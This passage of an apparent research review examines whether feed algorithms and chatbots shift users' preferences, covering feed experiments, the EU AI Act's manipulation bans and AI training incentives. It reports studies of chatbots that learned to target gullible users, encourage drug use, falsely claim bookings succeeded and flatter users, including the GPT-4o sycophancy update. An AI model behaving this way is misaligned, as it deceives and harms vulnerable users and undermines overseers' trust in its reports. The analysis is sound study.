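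Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed conservative posts more often and posts from news organisations far less often. By the end of the experiment, 11.7 per cent of the people who moved to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts and see their posts. If this explanation is right, experiments that take an algorithm away, possibly including the Meta experiments, will underestimate the effect it had when people first used it.

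The asymmetry may have another explanation, which is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed differ from other users in ways that make them respond differently. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The effect seems to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents.

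The outcome matters for preference manipulation because the survey asked people to rank policy areas by importance. Such a ranking is a preference in the ordinary sense, unlike an opinion about whether an investigation was fair. A deployed algorithm caused a small shift in the rankings, of 0.11 standard deviations.

### Reranking feeds from the browser

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model looked for political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved such posts down in some users' feeds and added them to others' for a week.

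People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than a control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Brief surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but the survey after the experiment did not. Nearly three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, even though they had agreed to take part in a study. Users of an ordinary feed get no such warning, and this result suggests that a change in ranking can affect their feelings without their noticing.

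Stray argued in 2021 that feeds could make political conflict more constructive, and he and his colleagues later tested the idea in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five algorithms to each treated participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The final sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds the researchers did not change.

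The five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. Only two algorithms had statistically significant effects individually: one promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from a range of reliable sources. But users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the added news, and the researchers found no improvement in users' well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side.

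Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that platforms have not yet maximised the attention they get from users. If X's algorithm missed a gain that outsiders could achieve with a browser extension, it seems less likely to have learned a subtle way to change users' preferences over many months. This is weak evidence, however, because X may not have been trying to maximise time on desktop computers.

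### Exposure, attitudes and lasting preferences

All of these experiments changed what people saw, and some also changed what they felt or thought. Whether the changes appeared to last depends on when the researchers asked.

| Experiment | Length of the change | Effect on political attitudes | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, chronological feed | 3 months | None detected | While it was running |
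| Facebook, fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected; 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out | While it was running |
| X, algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | While it was running |
| X, algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected | While it was running |
| X, fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | The day after |
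| Facebook, X and Reddit, five new algorithms | Up to 6 months | 0.027 standard deviations less polarised | While it was running |

None of these studies measured whether an effect lasted months after people left the feed that caused it. Gauthier and colleagues came closest, finding that people who left the algorithmic feed were no less conservative seven weeks later than people who stayed. But the researchers don't know what those people believed before they first used it.

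The experiments also measured political preferences and few others. Political scientists and economists led several of them and naturally asked about parties, policies and elections. If a feed had given someone a taste for gambling videos or expensive clothes, or made long books seem dull, the main results would not have shown it. The researchers didn't ask people whether they endorsed how they had changed, so even the shift on X can't be classed as manipulation by that test.

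### Who can run such experiments

Nyhan and colleagues could study every adult Facebook user in the country only because Meta let them. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta's staff helped write the code, and the study used Meta's own software to classify users as liberal or conservative. A company that expected results it disliked could also refuse to take part.

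Researchers who work without the platform are independent of it, but their methods have limits. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and their sample was too small to compare many kinds of people. Browser extensions work on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Extensions also can't access all of a platform's posts, so Piccardi and colleagues had to take hostile content from other participants' feeds in order to show people more of it. And a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

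Company employees have access that outsiders lack, but they can't always speak freely. Vendrov's and Nixon's employer required that their names be left out of earlier versions of the 2021 paper on values engineering.

The most important experiment for Russell's claim would test whether training over long horizons makes a recommender steer its users. It would mean training one version to maximise the next click and another to maximise clicks over months, giving each to a random group of people, and comparing what the groups come to want. Only a platform could do this, because a browser extension just reorders posts that a trained system has already chosen. Platforms already test such versions against each other when they decide what to launch, so the main addition would be a survey of users before and after.

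### What became of the sceptics' case

In 2021, Shah found no good evidence that feeds trap people in filter bubbles, and other sceptics doubted that feeds were driving polarisation. The Meta experiments mostly support these sceptics. Extreme bubbles were uncommon on Facebook, and popular remedies such as chronological feeds had no detectable effect on people's politics. Shah also warned that nobody could tell in advance whether changing a feed would do good. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge supports this warning, since its algorithms slightly reduced hostility between parties but also made the platforms slightly less pleasant to use.

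There is less support for the doubt that feeds change what people want at all. Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed changed people's political priorities, and one week of reranking changed how people felt about their political opponents. These effects are small, but the experiments were short compared with the years people spend on these platforms.

None of this confirms Russell's stronger claim, that algorithms change people because changed people are easier to predict. The X result fits a simpler explanation, given by one of zdgroff's readers in 2021, that the change is only a side effect. The algorithm showed people popular conservative accounts, some people followed them, and their views changed.

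Gauthier and colleagues came close to running the experiment zdgroff had proposed. They compared what both groups would see on a chronological feed and found, in a fairly small sample, that the people who had used the algorithm would see 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. They did not test whether those people's clicks had also become easier to predict.

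## Ethics scholars and the EU ban on manipulative AI

The experiments on feeds measured how far people's attitudes moved, but did not address whether a platform had wronged anyone by moving them. Ethicists took up that question after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a data firm was accused of profiling voters and exploiting their "inner demons" with targeted advertisements. In an influential answer, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making.

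People usually know when they are facing an argument or a threat, but they discover that they have been manipulated only afterwards, if at all, and then feel "played". Susser and colleagues give the example of a doctor's advertisement on a health website, which is harmless. It becomes manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and software shows it only to people flagged as possibly depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

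Susser and colleagues think the basic harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions for reasons they would endorse. Losing money is a possible further harm. Even a well-meaning manipulator who secretly gets someone to eat better does harm, because that person no longer understands why they act as they do. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could justify such manipulation.

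An engagement metric would score the psychiatrist's two campaigns equally if they brought in the same number of clicks. The autonomy account distinguishes them by how they got those clicks.

But in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. If they are right, ethicists need evidence about what happens to users over time, which recommender researchers also lack.

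### Slow change without a manipulator

The definition suits an advertiser who chooses whom to target. It is harder to apply to a recommender that has learned from click data to shift its users' tastes, because Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the shift. Their account also concerns particular decisions, such as a purchase or a vote, while a taste can change gradually through thousands of seemingly minor choices. A person who likes the result may never feel manipulated.

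Susser and colleagues do say that autonomous people must be able to endorse their own values and desires on reflection, and a feed could undermine that ability. But someone whose values have changed may sincerely endorse the new ones, as Alice did with her fast food.

In 2022, Franklin and colleagues suggested a way round this, arguing that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. They cited the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that hidden methods of changing preferences are wrong because they stop people from understanding why they want what they want. On this view, a user could object to a feed's influence while enjoying its results, and ordinary learning would remain acceptable. Applying the view would still require finding out how the feed had changed the user.

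### The draft ban and its critics

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in 2021, banned AI systems that used "subliminal techniques" in order to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius set out conditions for manipulation much like those of Susser and colleagues, including intent, secrecy and an exploited vulnerability. They observed that the draft echoed some of these conditions. The draft therefore had gaps similar to those in Susser and colleagues' account.

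Critics objected first to the word "subliminal", which suggests images flashed too fast to notice. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a meta-analysis that found that such stimuli had a small, statistically insignificant effect, so the draft Act would have banned a technique that barely works. The Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022) recommended that the ban drop its reference to subliminal techniques and also cover harm to society. The institute is best known for warning about extreme risks from AI, so at least one safety organisation was lobbying on manipulation.

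In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argued that the draft Act ignored much of what psychologists know about influence, including how preferences change. The OECD article made a similar case in more detail. A recommender can alter people's behaviour by how it arranges their options, and the new behaviour can carry over into other parts of their lives and create new preferences. Small influences can add up to a large change that no single step would reveal. Both papers argued that the law should recognise harm to people's time. The OECD article also called for informed consent to experiments that materially alter behaviour.

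The European Parliament widened the ban in June 2023, but Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, pointed out that it still covered only distorted behaviour. A system that distorted someone's preferences but caused harmful behaviour only much later might escape the law because the distortion had no visible effect at the time. They proposed banning AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

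Their proposal would have closed the gap but been hard to apply. They define a preference as almost any mental process that produces liking or disliking, and most advertising aims to influence such processes. A court would also need to know what someone's undistorted preferences would have been, and Carroll and colleagues had already found that choosing such a baseline is a value judgement.

### What the final Act changed

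The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces most of the changes between the draft and the final text to the Parliament.

| Element | Draft of 2021 | Final Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to behaviour | Used in order to distort it | Distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm, including financial |
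| Who suffers it | A person | A person or a group |
| Protected vulnerabilities | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
| Changed preferences | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The table covers two bans. Article 5(1)(a) concerns the technique a system uses, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns systems that exploit the listed vulnerabilities. The first ban applies only if the distortion also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

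In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission explains how it interprets these words, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. The Commission says a system can break the ban even if no human meant it to manipulate anyone. It gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in training on human feedback. The guidelines cite Carroll, Chan and colleagues' work on manipulation, so some safety research has reached the officials who interpret the law.

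### Two test cases

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a retired teacher that an investment has a guaranteed return and that the offer closes in ten minutes. He transfers €40,000 and loses it.

This technique is deceptive because the chatbot misled him with false information. It distorted his behaviour, since he wouldn't have paid if he had known the truth. The loss is a significant financial harm, and the chat log and bank statement connect it to the deception, so Article 5(1)(a) should apply. If the system had targeted him because age had made him easier to confuse, Article 5(1)(b) could apply instead, without proof that the system impaired his ability to make an informed decision. If he had lost only €20, the case would probably fall outside both bans, but ordinary consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm, could still protect him.

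Suppose a woman joins a video app to watch history documentaries and cello lessons. The company trains its recommender to maximise return visits over months. Two years later she mostly watches videos about celebrity feuds, finds documentaries dull and has sold her cello. She is healthy and solvent, and says she enjoys the app.

Whether the app used a banned technique is debatable. The Commission reads "subliminal" to include influence that affects people's values and opinions without their noticing, which is close to a broader definition that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman had recommended. But none of the videos she saw contained a lie, and the Commission classes personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they are based on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. The company could also argue that any manipulation was incidental and that it had taken precautions.

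Distortion is harder to show. The Commission says that people can make an informed decision only if they understand how the AI system may affect their behaviour, and few users of a feed understand that. But a regulator would have to identify a decision that the woman would not otherwise have made. The most obvious one is selling the cello, but she might have sold it anyway.

The case fails because the woman has not suffered the kinds of harm the Commission counts, which are damage to health or to financial and economic interests. The two years would not prevent a finding of harm, since the Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and treats lasting harm as more likely to be significant. If she had acquired a taste for online gambling and lost her savings, the case would be much stronger, though the regulator would still have to show that the feed was responsible.

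A regulator might try to avoid these problems by studying a whole group. The experiment on X showed that an algorithm had moved people's political priorities on average, without showing which individuals it had moved. But the Commission says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case, so a slight shift in millions of people would not qualify. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind warn in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that minor harm to individuals may amount to serious harm to a society.

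Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the harm of being manipulated from the harm that results, and note that Article 5 depends on the resulting harm. Susser and colleagues' earlier account centred on the harm of being manipulated. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and places it outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause significant harm. Susser and colleagues would say that the chatbot harms its users' autonomy, even if their better health justifies it.

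Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may suit the feed better. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including recommender systems, pose to society, so a regulator does not need to identify an injured individual. But The Regulatory Review, which describes designs that gradually change a user's preferences, reports the legal scholar Leiser's view that EU law may not deal with the more deeply embedded kinds of deceptive design.

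### Enforcement by December 2026

The bans have applied since February 2025, but regulators have barely begun to enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum says national enforcement could start on 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* puts the start a year later. Countries were slow to prepare. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only 8 of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

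The Commission's AI Office first used its investigative powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to companies that make general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety, security, copyright and training data, not Article 5, though these companies' separate code of practice also covers harmful manipulation. The same office oversees AI built into the largest platforms, so it would probably handle the woman's complaint about her feed.

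Lawmakers also amended Article 5 in 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes the two bans they added, which cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans began to apply on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act on the same day to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps. The EU can evidently act quickly when a harm has an obvious victim.

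No regulator appears to have fined anyone under the manipulation bans by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the bans can work, because enforcement had begun only four months earlier, according to the Commission's date.

### American verdicts on addictive design

Courts in the United States moved faster, using older law. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they built Instagram and YouTube. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the case focused on the design of the services instead of the content people saw. The jury concluded that the companies had deliberately made the services addictive and that executives knew it.

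The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as KGM, testified that she was hooked on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user* reports that by 13 she was harming herself and had depression, body dysmorphic disorder and social phobia. Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

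The jury compensated KGM for damage to her mental health, not for a change in what she wanted. Addiction does change what people want, since addicts crave things they may wish they didn't. But in this case the craving mattered because it led to illness. If the apps had shaped KGM's tastes but she had grown up healthy, she would have had no comparable injury to bring to court.

The verdict does show that a jury can assess influence spread over many years, without tying it to a single decision, when the influence ends in a recognised illness. Even then, cause is difficult to establish. Two of the twelve jurors disagreed, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) observes that the nine days of deliberation showed how hard it is to say how much of a young person's distress comes from social media. Google said it would appeal.

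A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case even further from preference change. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, state investigators posed as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received, and the jury had to decide whether Meta had broken consumer protection law.

### The case for starting with provable harm

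Many ethicists would defend this focus on harm that is provable now, and they have good arguments. A ban on changing preferences would require officials to decide which of a citizen's preferences are really their own. A government with that power could punish a feed for making people more religious or less patriotic, and claim to be protecting them. Requiring proof of significant harm limits this danger, because a regulator must then show that people were harmed, not just that they acquired preferences it dislikes. The Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly, partly because violations carry the highest fines.

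Susser and colleagues chose a narrow target because they wanted a concept that policymakers could use within the existing debate. They valued other scholars' work on how technology reshapes human life in general, such as work on "surveillance capitalism", but thought its concepts "too big to wield surgically". They published this explanation in 2019, when they made the choice, so it is good evidence that they set the broader question aside on purpose. But they did not discuss feeds that slowly change people's tastes, so this isn't evidence that they had considered that problem and rejected it.

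The current evidence also supports the ethicists. KGM could describe what had happened to her, whereas the best experiments on feeds have found little or no shift in attitudes. Regulators have limited staff, so if they pursued shifts that nobody can yet measure well, people with serious injuries would wait longer for help.

Rules against present harm can also prevent slow changes that nobody could prove. Susser and colleagues' first remedy is to collect less data about people. A system that knows less about someone's weaknesses is less able to exploit them, whether the effect takes a minute or two years. The tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s are an encouraging precedent. They concerned smoking's damage to health, but as Michigan Public notes, they also forced the industry to stop aiming advertisements at minors. That protected children from acquiring the desire to smoke, although no court had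 to treat the desire as an injury.

This indirect protection works only when the slow change and the provable harm have the same cause. A company could remove the features that make teenagers ill and still train its feed to keep adults coming back for years, whatever that does to their tastes. The ethicists' arguments are a good reason for regulators to deal with KGM's case before the cello player's, but they don't justify leaving the cello player's case unstudied, since regulators can't act on it without evidence.

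## Chatbots trained on user approval

The cello player's feed could only choose among videos other people had made. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, who may have told it about their health, their marriage or their doubts, and it can reply when that person objects. Companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, but a thumbs-up is as ambiguous as a click. If a man asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife and gives the reply a thumbs-up, he may already have wanted to leave, or the reply may have persuaded him.

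### When the reward function can change

In the 2024 paper about Alice and her fast food, Carroll, Stuart Russell and colleagues worked out what can go wrong when engineers train an AI system as if its user's preferences were fixed.

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states the world can be in, S, a set of actions the system can take, A, a transition rule, T, that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function, R. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

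M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in, and θ is any one of them. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The transition function gives the probability of the next states of the world and the person, given their present states and the system's action, aₜ. The system's actions can therefore change the person who will judge it.

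The framework covers changes in a person's cognitive state, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning from people's ratings can't reliably separate them.

Suppose that at each step an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. In his original state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. As a believer, he scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. Over ten steps, the scores add up as follows.

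| What the assistant does | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by Bob the believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If Bob scores each step by his preferences at the time, the assistant does best by converting him, provided it plans at least three steps ahead. Converting him loses 100 points at the first step, which the original Bob still judges, but gains 100 at every later step. The original Bob would never want the assistant to do this, while the converted Bob would always want it to. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no course of action is best for every version of the person.

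The ambiguity remains even if an engineer treats Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world and uses a single reward function that depends on it. The engineer would still have to choose whether to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that time or by those he has at some other time. The obvious choice, his preferences at that time, rewards the chatbot for converting him.

Most people would probably side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges, but after exercising she feels energised and does want them. Here many people would side with the later Diana, though others would call the nudge paternalistic. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it won't satisfy people who want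 the assistant to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana.

The numbers probably leave out whatever makes the two cases different, such as whether the person would endorse how the change came about. To include that information, someone would have to collect it for every kind of influence a general-purpose assistant might have.

### How ordinary training chooses a version of the user

Common training methods already favour one version of the user over others, usually without anyone having decided this. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning values each click by the user's tastes at the time, and under that rule the system converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues studied simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. They proved that if the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, changing the person becomes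 the best policy once the planning horizon is long enough.

Shortening the horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait is more likely to get the next click but leaves users disillusioned, so training discourages it only if later clicks count too.

Engineers can instead learn a person's reward function once and train the system to maximise that, which removes the direct incentive to change what the person will want later. But if the company records Bob's preferences while he is a believer, the system will keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

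Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing, and he comes to dislike a poet's life. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because it is still rewarded for serving his original ambition.

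People usually rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, so they judge it by the preferences they have after any influence it had on them. By that standard, the assistant should convert Bob even if it has only one step, because he would give it 100 points once converted and only 10 otherwise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the comparison with real training is loose. A paid rater who spends a minute on an answer about tax law probably keeps the same preferences. But the comparison helps explain why flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission can earn a good rating.

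Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count and found faults in all of them. Six of the answers are listed here.

| Whose judgement counts | Why it is attractive | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier versions of the person have no say in how they change |
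| The person at the start | There is no direct gain from changing later wants | It can lock in old preferences, or push Derek into a life he dislikes |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | It leaves room for natural growth | It gives no credit for improving on that growth, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | It rules out influence | The AI may be able to do very little |
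| Every possible version, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | It harms no version of the person | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule themselves. It allows influence that leaves no version of the person worse off, as a good maths tutor's might, and forbids all other influence. In the cases of Bob, Derek and Diana, the rule requires the assistant to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also considered giving priority to one version of a person, such as a better-informed self, but someone would have to decide which version should have priority.

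These toy examples use invented numbers, so they can't show how often a real assistant would face such conflicts. But they demonstrate that each of these rules can fail or become too cautious to be useful, even when a system has perfect information about what each version of a person wants. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help others whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

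### Training on simulated users

The theory shows that an incentive to influence raters exists, but a language model might never learn to act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot to give more answers like the highly rated ones, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

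The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rated it well for supporting them. In the second, the chatbot's tool for booking tickets failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

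The chatbot mostly behaved well at first, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and violence, and falsely telling users that their tickets were booked. When users were undecided about doing something, it left out the dangers, and it agreed with even the most extreme political views. This training also made versions of Google's Gemma 2 models much more harmful, including one more than three times as large as the first chatbot.

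In those tests every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy because many real people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. So the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2 per cent of users open to manipulation. Each conversation came with some background on the user, and for the manipulable users it suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users' harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to target the manipulable users even when the background did not describe them as gullible.

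This is the most worrying result for a company that judges a chatbot by averages, because 98 users in 100 would see nothing wrong. The usual safeguards did little to help:

- Mixing in standard safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data.
- Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.
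- Standard tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is true or useful, often showed no change after training. When only 2 per cent of users were manipulable, the test scores were the same as the original model's.

Adding safety examples improved the test scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer.

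The experiments had no real users, and the researchers admit that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The results show that chatbots trained this way will learn to identify manipulable users if there are any, but they don't show how many such users there are. Williams and colleagues cite as partial support a separate study by Wen and colleagues, in which chatbots trained on human feedback misled real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

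The training horizon was only one or two exchanges. Attempts to extend it to ten were too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably worse. The chatbots therefore learned to manipulate people with hardly any planning.

The chatbots mostly learned to exploit desires that users already had. In the therapy setting, users were tempted by drugs before the conversation began. The case of the undecided users is closer to preference manipulation, since the chatbot made them much more likely to choose the harmful action. But the researchers recorded these simulated users' actions, not their desires, and a person can try a cigarette once without coming to want another.

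### The GPT-4o update

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their warning, OpenAI made a milder version of the same mistake with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

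OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

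OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong. Its safety tests covered mainly harm caused by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

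OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users. But that research had not become part of the process for deciding whether to release a model, so nobody had to act on it.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own failure, and the company says only that user ratings likely played a role. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to present its users' feedback as reliable, so its admission that such feedback can favour agreeable answers is fairly strong evidence.

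OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. The 2024 experiments suggest that a general test could miss a model that flatters only a few susceptible people. The company also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users later regret, but, like a retention metric for a feed, it could still reward a model for changing what users want.

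Neither of OpenAI's statements reports any measurement of how the update affected users. Most users had it for only a few days, which is probably too short to change what many people want.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts were chosen because the forum had judged their writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. Reddit users may not be the best judges of a quarrel,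 but the models were not using the same standard as they were.

The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model in eight rounds of live chat. Some talked to a model set up to be sycophantic at about the rate of commercial models, and the rest to one set up not to be. People who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the others, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship.

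Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants who imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, found larger effects. It made no significant difference whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like, or whether participants believed it came from an AI or a person. Labelling answers as AI-generated would therefore probably do little to protect people from their influence.

Participants also preferred the answers that had made them less willing to apologise. In a 2025 preprint of the study, they rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. Training on those ratings would make a model more sycophantic, and training on return visits probably would too.

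Willingness to apologise is closer to a preference than the belief that one was right is, so this is some evidence that chatbots can change what people want. But the researchers compared two kinds of chatbot and had no control group who talked to nobody, so the gap may exist partly because the less sycophantic one persuaded people to make up. They also asked about intentions immediately after a single conversation, and some people who didn't want to apologise then may well have done so later.

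### Loss of autonomy in real conversations

People use chatbots for longer, and about more serious matters, outside experiments than in them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used AI models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of them, so no researcher had to read users' messages.

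The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a person's autonomy. It might distort the person's beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgements that are not authentically their own, or lead them to act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for harm, such as a user handing moral decisions over to the chatbot. They looked separately for signs that harm had happened, such as a user saying they regretted following its advice.

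| What the conversation could distort | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

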